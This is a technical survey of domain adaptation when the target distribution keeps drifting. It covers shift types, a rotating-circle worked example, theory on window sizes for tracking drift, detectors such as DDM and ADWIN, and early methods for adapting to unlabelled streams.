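# Domain Adaptation When the Target Distribution Keeps Changing

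## A target distribution that moves while the model is in use

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with using a model on data unlike its training data. Suppose a hospital's program for marking diseased tissue in MRI scans starts making mistakes after the hospital installs a scanner from another manufacturer, because the new images differ from the old ones. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, use this case to present the field's usual problem, in which there is plenty of labelled data from one population but little or none from the population of interest, because labelling takes time and money. Most methods perform static transfer, meaning they treat the difference between the two populations as fixed and try to adapt to it once.

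The gap between the training and target distributions often changes while the model is in use. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives three examples: sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads can shift within a day. Even if the data barely changes from one day to the next, after a year it may have little in common with the training set. The model then needs updating, usually without new labels, and the updates can themselves make it worse.

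### What a domain is, and how it can change

A domain, as Kouw and Loog define it, has three parts: a space of possible inputs, a set of possible labels, and a probability distribution. The distribution that matters here is the joint one, P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y | x) is the rule that links inputs to labels. The source domain is the distribution that the original labelled training data came from. The target domain is the distribution that the model is used on.

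The inputs can change while the rule that maps them to labels stays the same. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, give the example of a driving model trained in clear weather that then encounters fog or snow. Most of the field calls this covariate shift. Researchers on data streams also call it virtual drift because, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning under Concept Drift*, it doesn't move the correct decision boundary. Despite the name, virtual drift can make a model fail badly, because the model learned the boundary only where it had training data.

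Label frequencies can change too, as when a screening program moves to a region where the disease is more common. In this case, called label shift or prior shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. The rule relating inputs to labels can also change, which is called concept shift or real drift. In an example from Maharana and colleagues, the same road-surface features mean "safe" on a dry day and "unsafe" on a wet one.

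These categories overlap. If a disease becomes more common, P(y) changes, but so does P(x), because the mix of scans changes, and P(y | x), because a borderline scan is now more likely to come from a sick patient. Maharana and colleagues also list conditional shift, in which label frequencies hold steady while the inputs within each class change, for example when the cars in the training images were mostly sedans but the cars on the road are trucks.

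The formulas also leave out why the inputs changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), on maintaining models in production, separates drift from data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the recorded features. Corruption changes P(x) just as fog does, but the paper counts adapting to it as an error. Research on test-time adaptation mostly treats adapting to corruption as the goal, since its standard benchmarks test models on artificially corrupted images. Whether a model should adapt depends largely on whether someone can fix the source of the corruption, such as a faulty camera.

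### The setting

Wu and He (2020), in *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment*, define the moving-target problem as having one static source domain and a target domain that changes across time stamps 1 to n. The task at time stamp k is to improve the predictor for the current target, using the source domain and the target's history from 1 to k − 1. In their example, the source is book reviews and the target is film reviews. *Fight Club* was poorly received at first and became famous years later, so the relation between the two sets of reviews keeps changing even if the book reviews don't.

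Two distances describe such a sequence. The per-step shift, Δ, is the distance between the target distributions at consecutive time stamps. The cumulative shift is the distance between the source and the current target. If the move from the source to the first target counts as a step, the cumulative shift after t steps is at most tΔ, and it can be much less because the target can move away and come back. The troublesome case is a small Δ with a large cumulative shift. The source data may then cause negative transfer, meaning a model built with them does worse on the target than one built without them.

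The worked example below measures shift by variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two joint distributions assign to the same event. Wu and He also start with this measure.

### One rotation, two outcomes

In this example, the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. A straight line through the centre divides them into two halves, one labelled +1 and the other −1. A model learns this line perfectly at step 0. The true line then turns by 3 degrees at every step, but the model is not updated. This unadapted model is the baseline for everything that follows.

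After t steps, the two lines are 3t degrees apart. They disagree on two opposite arcs of 3t degrees each, so the unadapted model misclassifies 6t/360, or t/60, of the inputs. Its error rate is one in six after 10 steps and one half after 30, which is no better than chance. After 60 steps, the moving line has rotated 180 degrees and the labels have switched sides, so the model misclassifies every input.

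Monitoring only the inputs will not reveal the change, because P(x) is spread evenly over the same circle at every step. P(y) also stays at one half. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument. Any statistic that a monitor computes without labels is a function of x, so if P(x) does not change, neither does the distribution of the statistic, whatever happens to P(y | x). A larger sample or a better detector therefore does not help.

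This is also why the definition of a domain matters. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) characterises a domain by P(x) alone. Under that definition, taken literally, the whole rotation is a single domain with no shift, even though the model's error rises from zero to 100%.

The same rotation can also be applied to inputs that lie in two tight clusters, one positive and one negative, at opposite ends of a diameter. The model's boundary runs midway between their starting positions, and the clusters turn by 3 degrees a step. For 29 steps the unadapted model makes no mistakes. At step 30 the clusters have turned by 90 degrees and sit on its boundary. From step 31 it misclassifies every input until the clusters have turned by 270 degrees.

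Here the movement is visible in the unlabelled inputs. At step 1 they form two clumps, each 3 degrees from where a clump was at step 0. An algorithm can give each clump the label of the nearest clump from the previous step, then redraw the line midway between the two new clumps. Repeating this at every step keeps the error at zero for as long as the rotation lasts, with no labelled data after step 0.

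The two cases also show that movement in the inputs is only loosely related to a rise in error. On the even circle, the error rises from the first step even though the inputs do not move. With the clusters, the inputs move from the first step, but the error does not start rising until step 30.

Following the clusters requires two things that the current inputs cannot provide. The first is the assumption that each cluster keeps its label as it moves, because the unlabelled data would have looked the same if the labels had swapped at step 20. The second is data from the intermediate steps. Someone with data from only steps 0 and 60 would see two clusters in their original positions and could not tell that the labels had switched places.

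Wu and He ran a very similar experiment with noisy clusters and eight time stamps. (Their printed formula for the cluster centres would put both source classes on one point, but their results are consistent with opposite clusters making a half-turn.) A distance computed from the inputs alone grew until the fourth time stamp and then shrank, as if the target were returning to the source. But accuracy on the target kept falling, and the distance they propose, which uses labels, kept rising.

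No algorithm can follow some kinds of drift without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit. Without labels, a detector can pick up a change in P(x), alone or combined with a change in the labeling rule, but never a change in the labeling rule alone. Even when it correctly detects that the inputs have changed, the new labels are still unknown.

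The even circle is the harder case, although by variation distance it moves far less than the clusters. Its labels change on one input in sixty, so Δ is 1/60. If the clusters are narrower than 3 degrees, each step moves them entirely off their previous positions, and Δ is 1, the largest value possible. Kumar and colleagues instead measure how far the points of each class have to travel, and by that measure both cases move 3 degrees a step. The clusters are easier because of the empty space between them. A small step leaves every point on the correct side of the old boundary only if no points start close to that boundary.

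### Self-training and forgetting

The procedure that followed the clusters is a simple form of self-training. The current model assigns a label to each unlabelled example, and these machine-made labels are pseudo-labels. A new model then trains on the pseudo-labelled examples as if the labels were true. Kumar and colleagues write this as

θₜ = ST(θₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

where θₜ₋₁ is the previous model, Sₜ is the batch of unlabelled data at step t, and ST picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pseudo-labels. Their gradual self-training applies the rule to each batch in turn, starting from a model that learned from real source labels.

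On the even circle, the same rule does not improve the model. The old line perfectly fits the pseudo-labels it produced, so the updated model makes the same errors as the unadapted one. Most real problems fall between the two cases. A few pseudo-labels are wrong, the next model learns from them, and its mistakes go into the labels for the following batch. This is called error accumulation, and it can end in collapse, where the adapted model becomes less accurate than the unadapted one.

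Methods that update a model during use tend to make smaller updates. Maharana and colleagues give a general form in which each arriving batch changes the parameters by one gradient step on a loss that needs no labels. A common loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. Lowering it pushes the model towards more confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

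Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on newer data. It happens because the same parameters serve old and new data, and a training loss computed only on the new data does not penalise worse performance on the old. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary domain adaptation ignores forgetting because only performance on the target matters. In *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent forgetting by storing some earlier examples and penalising the new model when its predictions on them differ from the old model's.

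A model may have to forget old inputs to classify current ones correctly. By step 60, the clusters are back in their original places with the labels exchanged. A model that has followed them classifies every current input correctly but would misclassify every input from step 0, and no single boundary could classify both sets correctly.

### Neighbouring problems

Whether that model counts as a success depends on the research community judging it. Five settings share most of their vocabulary and many of their methods but differ in what the learner receives and what it must do well.

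| Setting | Which labels arrive, and when | Source data | Where success counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static transfer | Source labels at the start; few or none from the target | Usually kept during adaptation | The one fixed target |
| Concept drift | Labels for the stream itself, after each prediction, often late or incomplete | No separate source; old stream data kept or dropped by choice | The current distribution, at every step |
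| Continual learning | Labels with every new task | Earlier data mostly gone; many methods replay a small stored sample | All past distributions, and the current one |
| Gradual domain adaptation | Source labels at the start; none afterwards | Needed for the first model; gradual self-training then runs without them | The final target, sometimes each current one |
| Continual test-time adaptation | None once the model is in use | Not available | The current distribution, on predictions made as data arrive |

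Methods in the concept-drift row get the most labels. They are usually evaluated by "test-then-train", in which the model makes a prediction, then the true label arrives and the learner may use it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* adds a delay before the labels arrive, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls immediate labels an unrealistic assumption. In the even circle example, a learner that refits the line perfectly from labels that are d steps old errs on d/60 of the inputs. That error stays constant, whereas the error of a learner with no labels grows.

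Gradual domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from intermediate domains between the source and the target. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) evaluates only the final model, on the final target. Kumar and colleagues do the same, but they add that accuracy at every step may matter in an online setting, and say their analysis also covers this case.

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from unlabelled inputs. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes a fixed-target form, in which the target distribution stays the same, from a continual form, in which it drifts through a sequence. In the fixed-target form, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the model returns to its source weights before each new target. In the continual form, it keeps all its earlier updates, including any mistakes. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues,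 2022) introduced the continual form under strict conditions: the model has no access to source data, can use only the current batch, and is scored on the predictions it makes as it adapts.

Forgetting also means something different in continual test-time adaptation. Maharana and colleagues observe that continual learning tries to protect performance on earlier training tasks, whereas continual test-time adaptation mostly tries to protect the source model's general competence from before deployment. Judged by the table's last column, the model that followed the clusters to step 60 is perfect at test-time adaptation but fails completely at continual learning.

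Wu and He's setting doesn't exactly match any of the rows. They keep the source data and evaluate the model on the current target, and in their digit-image experiment they supply 100 labelled target examples at every time stamp. A result from one row may therefore not apply to another if the learner was given different data.

### Four words that do not mean what they seem to

Authors use "continuous", "continual", "gradual" and "evolving" inconsistently, so readers cannot infer the setting from a paper's title. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Continuous Domain Adaptation*, distinguish "continuous" from "continual". They define a continuous problem as one where an attribute such as age or angle varies smoothly, producing infinitely many domains. Wang and colleagues (2022) use "continuous domain adaptation" for any work on continually changing targets. *Progressive Conservative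 Adaptation for Evolving Target Domains* (2024) lists continuous and evolving domain adaptation as separate problems. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, treat them as one and add that some of the same work is called "gradual".

Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko introduced an early method in 2014, in a paper with both "continuous" and "evolving" in its title. Wang and colleagues classify the method as continuous adaptation, while *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training* (2021) classifies it as gradual. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) uses "evolving" more broadly, to cover drift, forgetting and class imbalance together.

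The word "gradual" can mislead because research on concept drift and research on domain adaptation use it differently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains that in the concept-drift literature, gradual drift is a period in which samples come from both the old and the new distribution, with changing probabilities. A smooth movement from one to the other is called "incremental" drift, and this is what gradual domain adaptation addresses. Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on a sequence that blends in more and more images from the final target, which is gradual drift in the concept-drift sense, and it did not help. Each newly added image already differed from the source by the full shift, so there was no small step for the model to follow.

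## 1991–2023: following a drifting target with fresh labels

Learning theorists first studied moving targets in an easy setting, where the learner sees the true label after every prediction. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, asked how fast a target can move before no algorithm can track it. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, gave a sharper answer and illustrated the problem with Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke in a world he no longer understood. In their version, he wakes regularly, answers one question, and hears the correct answer before going back to sleep. They asked how long he can nap each time and still get most questions right.

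### The model

Each waking is one time stamp and provides one labelled example. The inputs always come from the same distribution P(x), and at each time stamp a rule from a known class determines the correct label. The rule can change between time stamps, but consecutive rules disagree on a random input with probability at most Δ. Since P(x) is fixed, this probability equals the variation distance between the two joint distributions, so Δ means the same as it did on the evenly filled circle. The guarantees hold even for the worst sequence of rules within this limit.

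Because the target keeps changing, there is no final rule for the learner to find. Its task is to keep the probability of a mistake at or below some level ε at every step after an initial period.

The difficulty also depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. Rules with flat boundaries in n dimensions, known as halfspaces, have VC dimension n + 1.

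### How much history to use

Helmbold and Long's method keeps only the m most recent examples. It finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest of those examples' labels and uses it for the next prediction.

A long window contains stale labels. An example from i steps ago has the label that was correct at the time, and the current rule disagrees with that label with probability at most iΔ. The average over ages 1 to m is about mΔ/2. A short window has few stale labels, but many different rules fit a handful of examples equally well. If the target is fixed and the labels are clean, a rule that fits m examples has an error of roughly d/m. Without constants and logarithms, the total is

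error ≈ mΔ/2 + d/m

The derivative with respect to m is Δ/2 − d/m². Setting it to zero gives the best window and its error:

m = √(2d/Δ), error ≈ √(2dΔ)

A linear classifier with nine input features has d = 10. If Δ = 0.0005, the correct label changes on at most one input in 2,000 per step. The best window is then 200 examples, and the error is about 10%, half from each source.

| Window (examples) | Error from stale labels | Error from limited data | Total |
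|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25% | 20% | 21.25% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 400 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 800 | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |

Because Δ is under a square root, halving the error to 5% requires cutting the drift per step to a quarter. If the world changes at a steady rate per hour, the learner can achieve this by collecting labels four times as often. The best window then holds 400 examples but covers half as much time. Helmbold and Long suggest using their results to plan inspections on an assembly line whose machines slowly slip out of alignment and where each inspection is expensive or destroys the product.

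### An error floor

With a fixed target, the error d/m falls towards zero as examples accumulate, but with steady drift it stops falling at about √(2dΔ). Adding examples from before the best window then raises the error. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, draws the same contrast for estimating a probability distribution that changes over time.

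No algorithm can get below this floor. Helmbold and Long's proof uses n dusty roads of equal length, each with a water truck driving slowly along it. Each truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty. At every step the learner predicts whether a random point on one of the roads is wet, and then finds out. Points ahead of a truck are dry. One observation behind a truck reveals whether it is spraying, but until then any prediction about a point behind it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

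If the trucks together pass a fraction Δ of the total road length at each step, then after √(n/Δ) steps they have passed a fraction √(nΔ), so the next point lies behind some truck with probability √(nΔ). By then, an average of only half a point has landed behind any given truck, so the learner often has no evidence about it. For any algorithm, the probability of a mistake is therefore at least a constant times √(nΔ). This class of rules has VC dimension n, and the classes of halfspaces and axis-parallel boxes each contain a version of it.

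Theorists usually state these results as the fastest drift Δ that still allows an error of ε. Helmbold and Long's method tolerates drift up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)), and they proved that no algorithm can tolerate more than a constant times ε²/d for halfspaces or boxes. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithm, so the tolerable drift is of order ε²/d, which matches the upper bound up to a constant.

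However, that constant is large. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0005, the lower-bound theorem only rules out errors below about 1%. The 10% in the table shows how error scales with drift, and the achievable error on a particular problem may be much lower.

### Noisy labels and limited computing power

The analysis so far assumes that some rule in the class labels every current input correctly. In practice there may be no such rule, because the labels contain errors or the class is too simple. The learner then has to compare rules by how often each one is wrong, and the random error in those frequencies shrinks only as 1/√m. The error from limited data becomes √(d/m), and the unavoidable excess error (error beyond that of the best rule in the class) is of order (dΔ)^(1/3). In the worked example, minimising mΔ/2 + √(d/m) gives a window of about 340 examples and an excess error of about 26%. Halving that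 excess error would require reducing the drift to an eighth.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too long to be practical. Helmbold and Long offer a faster method for classes where it is easy to find a rule that fits a clean sample. It draws random subsamples from the window, fits a rule to each, and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements on the whole window. The drift it provably tolerates is smaller by another factor of d, at ε²/(d² ln(1/ε)) up to a constant.

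Ma, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found that the effect of label noise depends on computing power. They studied labels that flip at random, each with a probability below a fixed limit under one half. With unlimited computing power, the excess error scales with Δ^(1/2), as it does for clean labels. Their fast algorithm for halfspaces achieves only Δ^(1/3), and they show that no fast algorithm can do better under a standard conjecture about computational hardness.

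### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The best window depends on Δ, which a learner rarely knows and which can change. Helmbold and Long avoid this problem by setting the window from the desired error ε, but this assumes the drift is slow enough for ε to be achievable.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, choose the window from the data. At the best length, m = √(2d/Δ), a fraction mΔ/2 of the labels is stale. The expected number of stale labels is therefore m²Δ/2, which is exactly d. In the worked example this is 10 out of 200. A learner can use this number as a limit on mistakes, without knowing Δ:

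1. Start with the latest example and extend the window backwards.
2. At each length, check whether some rule in the class makes no more than about d mistakes on the window, and also stays within the limit on every shorter window that ends at the present.
3. Keep the longest window that passes.
4. Predict with the rule that stays furthest within the limits, and start again when the next label arrives.

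The current true rule makes about d mistakes on the ideal window, so the procedure never stops short of that length. It may choose a longer window, but the chosen rule must still make only about d mistakes on the ideal one. The two rules can therefore disagree on at most about 2d of the m examples in the ideal window, so the chosen rule's error is of order d/m. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this matches the error of a learner that knows the drift rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even when the rate varies.

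The limit in their proof is too large to be usable, though. It is d multiplied by a constant of at least 145, so with d = 10 every window of up to 1,450 examples would pass automatically. The method also relies on clean labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect rule for a fixed target makes about 10 mistakes on 200 examples, so a strict limit of 10 would stop the window at around that size even though the target hasn't moved.

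Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, handle the noisy case. They define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the error rates of any one rule in the class on the two distributions. This is never more than the variation distance. One example per step is too few to estimate this distance for each step, so their algorithm compares windows of examples. It starts with r = 1 and finds the largest difference in any rule's error rate between the last r examples and the last 2r. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm doubles r and repeats. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples.

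For two-class problems, the algorithm can avoid checking every rule separately, which would be impossible. It flips the labels of the newer r examples, leaves the older r unchanged, and looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes on all 2r. If nothing has changed, every rule gets roughly half the examples wrong, because a rule that is right about the older half is wrong about the flipped half. A rule that fits both halves well is evidence of drift, because it used to be right and is now wrong.

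When the two windows look alike, doubling the window reduces random error by more than the drift error it can add. When they differ clearly, at least one of the last 2r distributions is far from the current one, so a longer window would not help much. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term, and Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Testing only powers of two adds little error. In the table above, doubling or halving the best window raises the error from 10% to 12.5%.

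Measuring the drift from the data also avoids discarding useful history. If the target turns out to be fixed, the window grows to cover most of the data and the error tends to zero, whereas a learner that set its window from an assumed Δ would stay at the error floor. The floor is a problem only if the target keeps moving away from where it was. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a target that changes by Δ at every step but keeps switching between two similar rules, so it is never more than Δ away from its current form. Old labels stay nearly correct, and a long window works best.

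The algorithm needs an exact search for the best rule, which is infeasible for many classes of rules. An approximate search still works but gives a weaker guarantee. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) uses a similar data-driven window to set the width of prediction intervals, and the error again scales with Δ^(1/3).

### Drift detectors

Practical systems often use a drift detector, a program that monitors a model's errors and signals when to retrain. Nobody can observe the rule P(y | x) directly, so these detectors infer a change from a rise in the error rate (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*).

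The Drift Detection Method (DDM) records the lowest error rate so far and its standard deviation. According to the documentation for the Python library scikit-multiflow (*skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*), it issues a warning when the current error rate plus its standard deviation reaches the recorded minimum plus twice the recorded standard deviation, and reports a change at three times. If the lowest error rate was 10% after 900 predictions, the standard deviation is one percentage point, so the thresholds are 12% and 13%. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes other detectors that track the distance between consecutive errors or give recent errors more weight.

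ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts how far back it looks. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to work on any stream of bounded numbers. For drift detection the numbers are usually 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and considers ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest results and tests again. With n = n₀ + n₁ and a permitted false-alarm rate of δ, the basic threshold is

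√( ln(4n/δ) / 2h ), where 1/h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

With δ = 0.01 and 500 results on each side, the threshold is 16 percentage points, so an error rate of 10% would have to rise to 26% before ADWIN made a cut. With 5,000 on each side, a rise of 5.5 points is enough. The window grows while the error rate is stable, making the test more sensitive, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on false alarms and missed changes. They also give a version that saves time and memory by storing older results in blocks of increasing size and testing only the cuts between blocks.

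ADWIN's test resembles Mazzetto and Upfal's comparison of windows, but ADWIN tracks the errors of one model, while their comparison covers every rule in the class. One model's error rate can stay constant while the target changes. For example, if a learner already tracks steady drift with a good window, its error stays at the lowest achievable level, and ADWIN has no increase to detect.

Slow change is difficult for detectors in general. If the error rate climbs steadily across a window, the average rates in the window's two halves differ by only half the total rise. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. More broadly, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the change a detector finds depends on where it cuts the data.

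A drift detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors on one gradually drifting dataset by dividing the time between false alarms by the detection delay, then lowering the score for missed changes. DDM came first with a score of 29.6 when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, but last with 1.1 when it monitored a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream.

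Retraining on a schedule may work as well as using a drift detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect recordings. Naive Bayes had a better median rank with resets at fixed intervals than with the detectors DDM or ADWIN, but Hoeffding trees ranked better with either detector than with scheduled resets. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between resets and detectors. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, ranked near the top when retrained at intervals. A forest trained only on the first 100 examples did much worse, with 19% accuracy on the gradually changing insect stream, compared with 58% for one retrained on recent data.

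In the same experiment, forests retrained on the entire history beat forests retrained on recent data in eight of the 11 streams. On most of those streams, the recent-data forest had only 50 examples to learn from, so a shortage of data could explain much of the gap, which seems to contradict the window theory. On the insect streams, the recent-data forest had 500 examples and won. The streams also violate the theory's assumption that examples are independent. In one stream, which records forest types, repeating the previous label was right 91% of the time.

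### When the labels stop

As on the even circle, late labels add a constant error, while without labels a learner's error can keep growing. In the worked example, a learner with 10% error could reach 20% after 200 steps without labels and 50% after 800. Unlabelled inputs cannot help, because P(x) is fixed in this model too.

Hanneke and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner requests labels for only some inputs, and they bound how many it needs. But none of these methods can run without labels. Hanneke and colleagues' procedure counts mistakes, Mazzetto and Upfal's comparison involves flipping labels, and DDM and ADWIN use a record of which predictions were wrong.

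If the model's own pseudo-labels replace the missing labels, its measured error is zero. DDM and ADWIN then never raise an alarm, however far the target has moved, and the mistake-counting method keeps extending its window.

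## 2014–2020: the first methods for unlabelled streams of changing scenes

A learner can compare new inputs with old ones even without labels. In the mid-2010s, much of the work on domain adaptation used this comparison to align features. A neural network's early layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers, and its last layers use them to choose a label. Alignment adjusts the early layers until source and target images produce features with the same distribution, in the hope that a classifier trained on source labels will then work on both.

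### Aligning features once

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained three networks together. A feature extractor computes the features, a label predictor guesses the class from them, and a domain classifier guesses whether the image came from the source or the target. Their parameters are θ_f, θ_y and θ_d. If L_y is the label loss on source images, L_d the domain classifier's loss and μ the learning rate, the updates are

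θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The minus sign in front of λ means that the feature extractor is updated to increase the domain classifier's loss, while the domain classifier is updated to reduce it. The approach is called "adversarial" because these updates oppose each other. If training succeeds, the domain classifier can no longer distinguish the two sets of features.

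Ganin and Lempitsky trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested on the same digits blended into colour photographs. Accuracy rose from 57.5% without adaptation to 81.5% with it, while a model trained on target labels reached 98.9%. The method failed when the target was photographs of house numbers, which differ more from MNIST.

The method assumes one fixed target. If the target changes after training, the features of the new images may no longer match those of the source, because training never included those images. Pooling a whole day's images into one target does not solve this, since the pool as a whole can match the source even when its parts do not. Suppose half the source images show a busy junction and half an empty one, and the target images come equally from day and night. A feature extractor could give every daytime image "busy" features and every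 night image "empty" ones. The pooled features would match the source perfectly, but the classifier would label every daytime image busy and every night image empty, regardless of the traffic.

### Updating a subspace with every image

A few months earlier, Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014), in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, had treated the target as something that can change with every image. Their method keeps the feature extractor fixed and represents each domain by a subspace, a small set of directions that captures most of the variation in its images. The columns of a matrix U hold the source directions, and those of Pₜ hold the target directions at time t. When image zₜ arrives, the method takes three steps:

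1. Find the Pₜ that minimises r(Pₜ₋₁, Pₜ) + ‖zₜ − PₜPₜᵀzₜ‖². The second term measures how much of the image the subspace fails to reproduce, and r penalises a large move away from the previous subspace.
2. Realign the target with the source by computing Wₜ = UUᵀPₜPₜᵀ.
3. Classify zₜ using xᵀWₜzₜ as its similarity to each labelled source image x.

The method never trains on its own predictions, so a wrong label at one step does not affect the next.

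The main test used a traffic camera that took a picture every three minutes. The method received 50 labelled images, covering two and a half hours, and then classified later images by whether cars were at or approaching the junction. The score was average precision, which is higher when images with cars are ranked above those without. Over the next 24 hours, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) scored 74.4 without adaptation and 78.5 with it, each with an uncertainty of about three points. Over five days, the scores were 80.4 and 84.3, with smaller uncertainties. Day and night alternate, and the unadapted classifier scored higher over five days than over one, which suggests that the scene was not moving steadily away from the source.

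A second test did involve a long-term trend. The labelled images showed cars and trucks made between 1950 and 1954, and the test continued with vehicles made up to 2000. With features from a pretrained network, adaptation raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 85.9% to 89.7%. But it lowered the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar source image, from 84.6% to 82.0%.

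### Adversarial alignment in small steps

Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments*, applied adversarial training to a sequence of targets. They first train a source encoder (the feature extractor) and a classifier on labelled data, then freeze both. A separate target encoder starts as a copy of the source encoder. For each new target, training continues from the previous target encoder and minimises two losses:

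encoder loss = −E[log D(fₜ)]

discriminator loss = −E[log D(fₛ)] − E[log(1 − D(fₜ))]

Here fₛ and fₜ are source and target features, E is an average over images, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that features came from the source. Every update compares the current target's features with the original source features and uses the previous target only as a starting point.

In one test, Wulfmeier and colleagues squashed MNIST digits to half their height in five steps. On the final digits, the unadapted model was 84.1% accurate, a single alignment with the final target reached 87.1%, and step-by-step alignment reached 89.9%. Because the step-by-step method used more images, the researchers also tried a single alignment with all five targets pooled. This reached 87.6%, so the extra images explain little of the gain. When the researchers squashed the digits further, to 30%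 of their original height, adding steps helped until there were about 10 to 20, then made little difference.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested the method on finding drivable road in images from Oxford, with labels only for the morning. Without adaptation, mean average precision declined slowly from 91.6 in the morning to 87.1 in the evening, then dropped to 76.3 at night. They point out that the street lights had come on, which is a sudden change with no small steps to follow. A single alignment raised the night score to 78.7, and step-by-step alignment raised it to 80.2.

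Each update took 26 minutes on a graphics processor, which allows about 55 updates a day. Every update also needs source data, which can take up a lot of a robot's memory. A generator network that imitates the source features can replace the stored images, and this lowered the night-time score by less than one point. Wulfmeier and colleagues left the problem of forgetting to future work.

### Replaying earlier predictions

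Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains*, added a memory to this kind of stepwise alignment. After each step, their method stores a random sample of the target images together with the scores the model gave them. The next encoder starts from the previous one, Mᵢ₋₁, and becomes

Mᵢ = argmin over M of d(Mₛ(Xₛ), M(Xᵢ)) + λ · L_replay(C(M(X_p)), Y_p)

The first term is the distance between source features and current target features. The second is the replay loss, which penalises the classifier C if its scores on the stored images X_p differ from the stored scores Y_p. Except for the source labels, the stored scores are the model's own predictions, so replay preserves earlier mistakes as well as correct answers.

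Bobu and colleagues rotated MNIST digits through a full circle in steps of 45 degrees, with labels only for upright digits. After the last step, they tested the model on all eight rotations. Without replay, it was 96.0% accurate on the rotation it had just learned but 15.1% at 45 degrees, the first target. Its average was 45.7%, slightly better than the unadapted model's 43.0%. With replay, accuracy was at least 77% on every rotation. The paper reports an average of 90.4% for replay, the same as its figure for upright digits, but the eight results average 87.2%. A model trained with labels for every rotation scored about 97%.

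Replay made little difference to accuracy on each rotation when the model adapted to it, and helped almost entirely by preserving accuracy on earlier rotations. Storing 1% of past images rather than all of them lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. Increasing λ reduced accuracy on the current rotation, while accuracy on earlier rotations eventually stopped improving.

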